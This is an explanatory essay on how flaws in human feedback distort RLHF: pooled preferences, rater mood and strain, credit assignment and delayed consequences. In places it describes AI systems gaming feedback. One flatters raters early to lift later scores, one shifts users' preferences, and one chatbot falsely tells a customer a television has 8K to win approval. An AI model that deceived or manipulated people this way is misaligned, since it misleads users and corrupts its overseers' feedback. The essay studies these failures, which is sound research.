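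Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency does not average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would produce a better reward model. Their data are ratings of single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers.

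### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which instructions they followed and even the day of the week. They ask what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from choices pooled across contexts. Suppose it has unlimited comparisons, drawn uniformly from all pairs of answers, and can give each answer any score. It then ranks the answers by

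BC(a) = (1/N) · sum over all b of P(a preferred to b)

where N is the number of answers. Apart from scaling, this is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

The model fits its scores so that each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its observed win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must rank the answers by observed win rate.

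One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total, and give the two possible answers the following values:

| Answer | Value to richer students (80%) | Value to poorer students (20%) | Average utility | Win rate |
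|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | −1 | +10 | **1.2** | 20% |
| Gives general advice only | 0 | 0 | 0 | **80%** |

The reward model scores general advice higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave out the grant, although mentioning it has the higher average utility. More comparisons would not help, because students could make the same choices even if general advice were better on average. For example, if the grant information were worth only +2 to poorer students, its average utility would be −0.4 and general advice would be better, but every student would still choose as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons alone.

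Under mild conditions, the two orders agree if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every answer. Ordinary random error may be close to this kind of noise, but the effect of a group with a large stake in one particular answer is not.

With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, the result also depends on which other answers are in the pool, even if nobody's preferences change. For example, we could add four clumsier versions of the grant message. Everyone likes them less than the original, but poorer students still prefer them to general advice, while richer students rank them last. The original wins 20 per cent of its comparisons with general advice and all its comparisons with the clumsier versions, an average of 84 per cent. General advice wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with each version of the grant message, so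 the original now ranks first.

Language models usually write the answers that raters compare, and these can cover so narrow a range that raters never see the kind of answer they would prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation within each country in the values people wanted answers to express. But when models wrote sets of four answers to the same everyday prompts, only 15 per cent of the sets, on average, included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent.

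Whether a reward model should follow average utility is debatable. Doing so requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses, and it lets a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. But developers who pool comparisons have already chosen a voting rule, the Borda count, usually without meaning to. Under that rule, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

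Hidden context also has measurable effects in real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, but one trained on both sets did so for 25.1 per cent. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. Penalising answers with a wide range cut the rate to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

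### Total reward or good decisions

Even raters who want exactly the same thing may judge behaviour by a different criterion from the one the learning method assumes. The usual assumption is that people compare short clips of behaviour by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash comes after it ends, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

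They measure decision quality by the regret of a clip, which is different from a learner's regret over the whole of training. Let V\*(s) be the best return available from state s. If actions have predictable effects,

regret of a clip = V\*(first state) − (partial return + V\*(last state))

Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a partial return of −2 and a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of two steps away has the same partial return but a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A rater who judges by partial return has no preference between the clips, while one who judges by regret prefers the first.

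To test the two models, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about clips of a delivery van on a grid. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret predicts better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The participants had learned the game's rules and rewards beforehand, so they could spot good decisions more easily than many raters can.

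The difference changes what a learner infers. In the five-step example, suppose raters choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. The true reward is −1 for every step, but the step rewards that best explain the raters' choices under that assumption are 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that these inferred values are the optimal advantage, the amount by which each action falls short of the best one available.

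If the learner recovers the optimal advantage function exactly, treating it as the reward does no harm in the original environment. The best action in every state scores 0 and the rest score less, so the best policies stay the same. With small errors, however, a loop may have a positive total reward, and the agent can then gain by repeating it forever. The inferred rewards also depend on the layout. If someone builds a wall across the short route, the inferred rewards still favour steps towards the wall, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would lead the agent to find a way round.

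The two models coincide for complete answers to the same prompt, because both answers start from the same state and nothing follows them. They can differ for one reply in a longer conversation, which a rater might judge by its immediate appeal or by how well it sets up the rest. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes how developers can steer raters towards a chosen way of judging by training them and redesigning the interface.

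### What averaging removes

Developers often respond to noisy comparisons by collecting more of them. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much this can help. Their learner produces one trajectory in each of K episodes, and M sources compare it with a trajectory from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal rater's, but for each source these differences add up to at most ω over all the episodes.

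Regret here is once more the total loss during learning, measured by how often the ideal rater would prefer the learner's trajectory to the reference. When the learner already knows how actions affect the environment, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm is at most

√(K/M) + ω

and no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. Suppose K is 10,000 and each source is off by one percentage point on average, so that ω is 100. With one source, both terms are 100. With 100 sources, the first falls to 10 but the second is still 100. Averaging removes errors that are independent across sources, but not a bias that they share. Biases in opposite directions may cancel, but the guarantee has to cover cases where they don't.

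Treating the pooled verdicts as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard algorithm that does this has regret of about ω√K, up to a maximum of K. In the example, that is 10,000, the number of episodes. Their algorithm limits how much biased verdicts can distort the fit by giving less weight to comparisons about which its estimates are still uncertain. To set these weights, it needs an upper bound on ω, which developers would rarely know for real raters.

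Having more raters judge the same trajectory also gives the learner no more information about the environment. If the learner has to discover how its actions change the environment, the regret bound includes a term that does not shrink as M grows.

All of this assumes a single ideal rater, and Shi and colleagues leave users with different goals to future work. In the college example, if the ideal is a richer student's view, every poorer student's verdict on the grant counts as an error. Poorer students don't adopt the richer student's view as training goes on. If the chatbot keeps facing this choice, their total deviation therefore grows in proportion to K, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss per episode will fall.

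## Raters whose internal state changes

A rater's internal state changes as they read a long answer. A confusing second paragraph may make them impatient with a clear fifth one, and a mistake they catch early may make them doubt the rest. Their rating of a passage then depends on both the passage and the state the earlier text left them in.

A rater's internal state can also affect their judgments. Someone who has spent the morning reading reports of abuse may judge the next answer differently from someone who has just started work. A learner can in principle predict how a rater will react to an answer's text, but the text contains no information about what the rater read earlier.

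### Internal states in animals

The idea of an internal state comes from neuroscience. *The Emergence and Influence of Internal States* (Flavell, Gogolla and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on partly hidden variables, such as fear, hunger and arousal, that affect what an animal perceives and does. These states often affect many things at once, outlast their trigger, grow with the strength of the stimulus, spread to other stimuli, and feel good or bad. A fear of flying, for example, raises the heart rate, persists after the flight, gets worse in turbulence and may extend to helicopters.

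Researchers cannot observe an internal state directly, so they infer it from behaviour and physiology. One tool is the hidden Markov model, which assumes that an animal switches between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for making choices. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* applies such a model to monkeys that pursue or reject opportunities. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice switch between several performance states while sorting sounds or images. In *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) suggest that patterns of activity in the hypothalamus may encode a state's strength and duration.

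Most of this evidence comes from animals. Flavell and colleagues expect the general principles to hold for people too, but they don't set out to show this in their review, and none of these experiments involves someone comparing two chatbot answers. The research makes it reasonable to include a persistent hidden state in a model of a rater, but it doesn't show how much such a state changes ratings or in which direction.

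### Measured changes in people's judgements

A few studies of people come closer. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) recruited 312 participants to estimate quantities after reading background information and an anchor, a number that tends to pull estimates towards it. When the anchor came first, their estimates moved on average 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68 per cent when it came after the information. What people had already read changed how they used the same facts. However, the study tested estimates with a right answer rather than preferences.

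Some evidence also suggests that errors cluster in time. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) examines two crowd workers with over 50,000 annotations each. Their accuracy on one set of tasks correlated at just over 0.3 with their accuracy on the next few sets. Tiredness could produce this pattern, but so could practice or a run of difficult tasks.

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones, shifted by one step, so the change was not random. The study involved only one person doing interpretive work, and nobody recorded that person's internal state.

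*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high consistency when people rated the similarity of the same two responses again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. The repeated preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent, so stability seems to depend on what raters have to judge. Repeating a rating can show that a judgement changed, but not whether the rater's mood caused the change.

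### The rater state hypothesis

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that raters under psychological strain prefer replies that acknowledge their feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror their emotions and delay advice. Journalists and researchers have documented such strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe text, who face repeated exposure to violent material, high daily volumes, precarious contracts and little support.

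Workers' strain could affect preference data in two ways. Workers may move between safety labelling and ranking answers, or the ranking work may include prompts about self-harm and violence. But the documented strain comes mainly from related jobs rather than ranking. According to the paper, nobody has shown how common such conditions are among people who rank answers for RLHF, or whether the conditions affect their choices.

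Its calculation assumes that unstrained raters choose a warm reply over a practical one 50 per cent of the time, that strained raters do so 65 per cent of the time, and that strained raters supply a fifth of the comparisons. The warm reply then wins 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 53 per cent of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this exactly gives the warm reply an extra reward of 0.12. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, this extra reward multiplies the warm reply's odds against the practical one by 1.13 when β is 1 and by 3.3 when β is 0.1. The strained raters' share of comparisons and the size of their shift are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

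Collecting more comparisons does not remove the three-point shift if the mix of raters stays the same. Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and make one comparison each, a correlation of 0.1 within groups makes the data only as informative as 48 independent comparisons. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same workforce would not expose the bias, because a model that had learned the bias would predict those comparisons well.

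The paper makes five predictions that could turn out false:

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Companies' records of individual raters |
| Models show the predicted style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual ones | Outputs from available models |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma | Models with documented differences between their raters |
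| On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to advice | The same |
| On ambiguous safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often and refuse less | The same |

Only the exposure prediction concerns raters directly. The other four concern model outputs, which could look the same for other reasons, such as a company's decision to make its product warm. The planned pilot study would check whether the proposed measures of style are reliable by comparing three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, from successive stages of training. A positive result would not be evidence about strained human raters, because GPT-4o judged the newly generated comparisons used in the preference stage.

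Companies may already have records that could help test the hypothesis. If raters' choices stay stable within sessions and over time, after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis loses support. If choices drift as exposure grows, an experiment could test the cause by comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions. According to the paper, such an experiment would need ethical review because it could traumatise raters again.

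### A mathematical model of the rater

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, leave open what the hidden state is. It could be an emotion, or a number from 0 to 1 for a reader's confidence that a text is heading somewhere coherent. Their model has these parts:

- At each step h, the learner sees a state s_h and chooses an action a_h. The probabilities of the next observed state depend only on the current state and action.
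- The rater has an internal state u_h, which the learner never sees.
- A generator w_h gives the probability of each possible u_h. It takes in the whole history of observed states, actions and internal states, along with the current state and action.
- The rater responds at p of the H steps, called the feedback times.
- At each feedback time, the rater's satisfaction is a reward r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h).
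- The learner receives feedback o_h, drawn from a distribution that depends on this reward. It might be a thumbs up with probability σ(r_h), for example. In a comparison, it depends on the difference in reward between two trajectories.

The value of a policy is the average of its total reward over the feedback times.

In the notebook problem, u could be the reader's confidence in the solution. A reader who catches the slip in step four loses confidence and may then mark down the correct multiplication in step six, "90 × 2.50 = 225". A reader who misses the slip may approve the same line. The generator represents this link between an earlier step and a later rating.

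Different choices of internal state and feedback times give familiar methods:

| Method | Internal state | Feedback times |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | The same constant throughout | Every step |
| RLHF with a final verdict | A score computed from the finished trajectory | The last step |
| Process supervision | The rater's implicit judgement of the work so far | Every step |
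| Feedback on passages | The rater's implicit judgement of the work so far | The end of each passage |

In this model, the learner sees the environment's state but not the rater's internal state, which may depend on anything that came before. For example, a rater reading paragraph nine can remember paragraph one. In a standard partially observed decision process, the learner cannot see the environment's state, and the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the action. Because of these differences, Kausik and colleagues could not rely on existing theorems about the standard process.

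*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) keeps the standard process and includes people's beliefs and feelings among the hidden states that motivate it. The learner estimates the probability of each hidden state from its observations, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to those estimates. More comparisons reduce the sampling error, but errors in the learner's model of the hidden states still distort the reward.

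Their guarantee also requires the hidden state to forget its past quickly. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from two different hidden states, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the observations they produce. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

If a rater has two moods, and each persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9, then κ_P is at most 0.2. The guarantee then requires κ_Φ to exceed about 0.92, which means the two moods must produce almost the same observations. Internal states typically persist, so this condition is hard to meet. Inference may still work when the condition fails, but the guarantee no longer applies.

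### A policy that ignores history

Kausik and colleagues use a small example to show why memory can matter. It has two observed states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Every episode starts in s₁. Whatever the agent does, the next state is s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The agent earns 1 if it chooses a₂ until s₂ first appears and a₁ from then on. Otherwise it earns 0.

We could think of s₂ as a user's message "I see" and s₁ as any other message. Action a₂ is to keep explaining, and a₁ is to move on. The user wants explanations until they first say "I see", and none afterwards.

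An agent that remembers the conversation can earn 1 every time. Now take a policy that knows only the current state and the step number. It can get the first two steps right, because a user in s₁ at step two cannot yet have said "I see". At step three, s₁ can follow two histories:

| States at steps one to three | Probability | Correct third action |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₁, s₁ | 1/4 | a₂, keep explaining |
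| s₁, s₂, s₁ | 1/4 | a₁, move on |

The policy cannot distinguish these histories, so it chooses a₂ with the same probability q after each. For any q, it fails at this step with probability (1 − q)/4 + q/4 = 1/4, so its value is at most 3/4. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes and is at least 2,500 after 10,000 episodes.

This loss occurs only if the current state leaves out the history. A robot that acts only on its latest camera image could have this problem. A language model normally conditions on the whole text so far, so it has the information it needs. A reward model that reads the full answer can also learn that an early slip lowers later ratings, but one that scores each step without the earlier steps cannot.

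### The cost of treating history as the state

The simplest remedy is to redefine the state as everything that has happened so far, so that ordinary reinforcement learning applies again. But with S observed states, A actions and H steps, there are on the order of (SA)^H possible histories. For two states, two actions and 20 steps, that is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The learner would estimate the next-state probabilities separately for each history, even though they depend only on the current state and action, which have just four combinations.

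Kausik and colleagues' two main algorithms, POR-UCRL and POR-UCBVI, learn the environment from the current state and action and use the history only to learn the reward. POR-UCRL keeps every model consistent with the data and follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. If that policy does worse than expected, the new data help rule out the model that overestimated its value.

After K episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of POR-UCRL is at most

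(p · S · √(HA) + sum over feedback times of √(d_E · d_C)) · √K

The first term in the brackets comes from learning the environment. With the number of feedback times fixed, it grows only as √H, whereas treating the history as the state makes it exponential in H.

The second term comes from having to learn the rater. The eluder dimension, d_E, measures how many cases in a row the learner can meet that its earlier data do not settle, and d_C measures the size of the class of possible reward functions. If there is one final rating that depends on a linear score of d known features, both quantities are about d, so the second term is also about d.

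The saving therefore occurs only if the rater's reactions have a simple structure. If any history could produce any reaction, as in a combination lock that opens only for one exact sequence, the second term can become exponential. The saving on the first term also matters little for a language model writing a single answer, because developers already know what happens when the model adds a token.

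### When the comparison becomes the score

These two algorithms learn from ratings of one trajectory at a time. Kausik and colleagues prove that treating a pair of policies as a single agent, with the comparison result as its score, does not make the algorithms work with comparisons unless all policies are equally good. The algorithm would look for the pair with the largest gap, V(π₁) − V(π₂), which consists of the best policy and the worst.

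Suppose policies A, B and C have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. If users see both outputs, the regret of a comparison is the best value minus the average of the two:

| Pair | Gap | Average value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | **0.7** | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A and A | 0 | **0.9** | **0** |

An algorithm that maximises the gap settles on A and C, which adds up to a regret of 3,500 over 10,000 comparisons. The better it is at maximising the gap, the sooner it settles on this pair.

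In the repaired version, the learner keeps the set of models that fit the comparisons so far. It considers only policies that would be best under at least one of those models. It chooses the pair of these policies whose gap is most uncertain and updates the set of models with the result.

For example, the learner might estimate from the data that A's value is between 0.8 and 1, B's between 0.7 and 0.95, and C's between 0.1 and 0.4. C cannot be the best, so the learner drops it and compares A with B until it can tell which is better. Regret per comparison falls from 0.35 to 0.05, and then to 0 once only A remains. With the sets of models that POR-UCRL uses, total regret grows in proportion to √K, as it does for single ratings. The procedure requires a search over policies and models that would be impractical for a large language model. Kausik and colleagues present it mainly as a guide for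 designing practical algorithms.

Standard RLHF avoids this problem because its policy maximises the score of each answer, not the gap between two. Comparing every new policy with a fixed reference also works, since the gap can widen only if the new policy improves. But half the outputs that users see still come from the reference.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The general model allows random internal states, but the algorithms' guarantees assume that the observed history determines them exactly. This assumption fails when a tired person and an alert person read the same text, or when one person reads it in different states on different days. The history also covers only the current episode, so it leaves out the strain from earlier tasks that the rater state hypothesis is about.

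Random changes in a single rater's mood can mislead a learner in the same way as pooling the choices of richer and poorer students in the college example. Suppose a reply has a reward of 3 when the rater is in a good mood and −1 when the rater is in a bad mood, and the moods are equally likely. Its average reward is 1. The rater gives it a thumbs up 95 per cent of the time in a good mood and 27 per cent in a bad one, or 61 per cent overall. From that overall rate, a learner that assumes a fixed state infers a reward of only 0.45. Another reply with a reward of 0.8 in both moods gets a thumbs up 69 per cent of the time, so the learner ranks it higher although its average reward is lower.

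The learner must also start with a class of possible functions that includes the true one, both for how history produces internal states and for how those states affect reward. Nobody has validated such a class for human reactions. A very flexible class is more likely to include the true function, but it generally makes d_E and d_C larger, which weakens the guarantee.

The guarantees also assume a single rater, or raters who all react in the same way. They fail if raters differ in lasting ways, because the same history then leads to different internal states. Developers could add the rater's identity to the observed state, but they would need enough data to learn how each rater or type of rater reacts.

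### Moods as preferences or errors

In Kausik and colleagues' model, the reward depends partly on the rater's internal state, so a policy that leaves the rater more satisfied has a higher value. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* treats a shift in that state as a source of distortion in the preference data. Both rewards depend on a hidden state, but the two papers differ on whether a system should optimize for that state.

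Whether to remove the effect of a rater's internal state from a rating depends partly on whose state it is and what caused it. If a rambling answer frustrates a user, the frustration is useful information about the answer, and removing its effect would make the rating worse. A paid rater's exhaustion after a long shift is different, because future users won't share it. A user's distress may be a good reason to change the tone of replies to that user but not to everyone else, so the system should treat the distress as part of the context instead of averaging over it.

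The hardest case is when the system itself creates the rater's mood. Suppose flattery in the first of ten passages raises every later rating by 0.2. This adds 0.2 to the total reward if the rater gives one rating at the end, but 1.8 if they rate each passage, because nine later ratings rise. More frequent feedback can therefore increase the reward for influencing the rater early, unless raters recognise the flattery and mark it down.

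*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this problem more generally. If developers assume that preferences are fixed, their methods may reward a system for changing users' preferences in ways the users don't want. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and finds that each either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. None gives a general rule for which changes in a person's state a system should respect.

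Developers can still deal with some of the clearer errors. If they record the time of each rating and the tasks that came before it, they can check whether fatigue or distressing material changes raters' choices. Assigning tasks in random order would prevent one system's answers from all reaching raters at the end of a shift. Random order would not remove a preference for warm replies shared by tired raters, because they would favour those replies whichever system wrote them.

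## Ratings that come late, and consequences that come later still

In ordinary RLHF, people rate an answer after its last step but before anyone has acted on it. This creates two delays, even when the raters are perfectly consistent. The rating delay runs from a step to the rating that covers it, so the learning algorithm has to divide credit among the steps. The consequence delay runs from the rating to the effects of the answer, so the rating is partly a prediction of those effects.

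### One score for every token

A policy-gradient method trains a model by changing the probabilities of the tokens it has written. Each token contributes

credit × gradient of log π(token | everything before it)

to the update. Positive credit makes the token more likely in that context, and negative credit makes it less likely. Ideally the credit would be the token's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state.

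A final rating doesn't contain that information. In standard RLHF, as *RED* (2024) describes it, the reward model's score arrives at the last token. Every earlier token has a reward of zero, apart from the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several answers to one prompt and gives every token of answer i the same credit:

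A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model reaches €360 in half its answers to the notebook problem, and those answers earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so every token of a right answer gets +0.5 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.5. These figures leave out the division, which here would only double them. In the solution that ends at €382.50, the nine correct steps get the same −0.5 as the false line "200 − 120 = 90". That line gets +0.5 in the lucky solution because the final answer is right.

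Averaging reduces these mistakes. If one in ten answers with the false line reaches €360, the line's average credit is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The line "200 × 2 = 400" appears in both right and wrong answers, so its average credit is about 0. GRPO can therefore train the model to avoid the false line even though some updates reward it.

Estimating a single step's effect from ratings of whole answers takes a lot of data. With a credit of ±0.5 per answer, the standard error of the average credit after n answers is 0.5/√n. If a step changes the chance of success by one percentage point, it takes 2,500 answers just to make the error as small as the effect.

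The scores must also differ within the group, because a prompt contributes nothing to the update if all its answers receive the same reward (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*). If every answer reaches €360, some of them by luck, the model learns nothing about the false line.

Longer trajectories make the problem worse. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per answer on a mathematics competition. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a run that long, one wrong tool call at turn three can lead to dozens of correct actions receiving the same penalty as the mistake.

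### Predicting the score before the end

One remedy is a value function, V, which gives the average final reward the policy earns when it continues from a partial answer. A step's credit is the change in V across that step. In the notebook problem, V starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 after the false line. Suppose it then falls to 0 if the model multiplies 90 by 2.50, but rises to 1 if the model multiplies 80 by 2.50.

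| Step | €382.50 solution: uniform credit | €382.50 solution: change in V | Lucky solution: uniform credit | Lucky solution: change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3, each | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4, the false line | −0.5 | **−0.4** | +0.5 | **−0.4** |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| 7 to 10, each | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

With V, the false line gets −0.4 in both solutions. Uniform credit gives it that value only on average over many answers. But V measures the chance of success, not the quality of the reasoning. Although step six of the lucky solution contradicts step four, it gets the most credit because it leads to the right result.

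All of this assumes that someone knows V. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict V. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) checked such a network on competition mathematics against 256 sampled completions from each step. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer.

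The usual check, a measure of fit called explained variance, would not have revealed this. The networks scored between 0.7 and 0.9, but a network might achieve that partly by predicting which problems are easy, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

PPO has two further problems with long answers. Developers often start the value network from the reward model, which has learned to score finished answers rather than partial ones. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that with this and other default settings, answers became much shorter and performance fell. PPO also commonly multiplies the influence of later rewards by 0.95 for each token of distance, so a score 100 tokens away counts for only 0.6 per cent of its value. To fix both problems, *VAPO* (2025) first trains the value network on the final scores of answers from a fixed policy, and drops the 0.95 factor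 from that network's training.

Developers can also estimate V by sampling completions from each step, but this takes a lot of computing. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the completions used 91 per cent of all generated tokens, and plain GRPO was more accurate for the same amount of computing.

### Redistributing the score

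Another approach moves the reward itself. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network g on completed trajectories to predict the final return after every step. The reward for step t becomes

g(steps 1 to t) − g(steps 1 to t − 1)

with g equal to 0 before the first step. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except g's prediction for the whole trajectory. If the prediction differs from the actual return, a correction at the end makes up the gap. Every trajectory therefore keeps its total reward, and the best policies stay the same even if g predicts badly.

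In one of RUDDER's test tasks, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. The best opening loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 after the last move. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. A network that recognises the best opening can award the 150 points straight away, so the agent no longer has to connect them to moves it made long before. RUDDER learned this task much faster than the methods it was compared with.

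RUDDER's advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 and slower on 20. RUDDER assumes that important steps leave patterns that g can recognise. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution can create spurious rewards, and that the type of network they use struggles with very long sequences.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid training another network. A typical reward model already computes attention weights, which control how much it draws on each token when it forms its score. They average the weights in its last layer and give token t the reward α_t · r, where r is the final score and the weights α_t add up to 1. They compared this with leaving the score at the end and with spreading it evenly:

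| Average reward during training | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | **8.32** |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | **9.18** |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | **6.55** |

In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieves most of the gain, although it carries no information about which tokens matter. Much of the benefit there seems to come from giving rewards sooner rather than from finding the right tokens. The film reviews are better evidence for using attention to distribute the reward, since spreading it evenly made the results worse.

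The method assumes that attention reflects a token's contribution to the score. It also gives every token a reward of the same sign, because attention weights are never negative. If the lucky notebook solution gets a positive score from the reward model, the false line gets a positive reward too, and an especially large one if its attention weight is high. *DRACO* (2026), which divides credit using rubric checks that cite particular steps, gives a similar example. In a successful seven-step trajectory, the two strongest steps each received three times as much credit as the two weakest, but the weakest steps still received positive credit even though the rubric had flagged them as faulty.

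Predicting success is also different from knowing what caused it. Zhang proves that a text record is sometimes not enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed. For example, an agent might retry a request exactly when a server is busy and succeed at every task, while the log never mentions the server. The log would be the same whether retrying is necessary when the server is busy and harmless otherwise, or unnecessary when the server is busy and harmful otherwise.

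Redistribution preserves the total score, including any mistake in it. If raters approve of an answer that later does harm, these methods divide up the undeserved approval without correcting it.

### Rating a forecast

Liang and colleagues give a formal account of the consequence delay. Let z be a person's internal state after a conversation with an AI system, and s the state of the world. EU(s, z) is the total utility the person can expect from then on, given what they will do. The paper distinguishes two values:

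- The **foresight value** is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the person believes possible after the conversation.
- The **hindsight value** is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that a separate world model considers possible.

The conversation affects both values because it changes what the person decides to do. It also affects the foresight value by changing what the person expects to happen.

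Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the one on offer has a 20 per cent chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it is not, and leaving without it is worth 0.

| The chatbot's claim | Customer's belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It probably lacks 8K" | 20% | Leaves | 0 | **0** |
| "It has 8K" | 95% | Buys | **0.9** | −0.6 |

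A rater who scores the conversation by its foresight value prefers the false claim. A chatbot can raise that value by improving the outcome or by raising the customer's expectations. Here it has no better television to offer, so it can only raise the customer's expectations.

The customer in this example is mistaken about a present fact, so partial observation would be enough to explain the error. Liang and colleagues distinguish this from their own problem, which concerns predictions about what happens after the conversation. But their shopping experiment does not fully separate the two. The televisions' features are already in the chatbot's table during the conversation, so a rater who could read the table would not need hindsight.

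### Simulated hindsight

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. A world model then predicts the result, such as whether the product has the required feature. The rater compares two such episodes, and the developers train the chatbot on the rater's preferences in the usual way. The world model must not receive the chatbot's claims as input, because they could influence the outcome it predicts.

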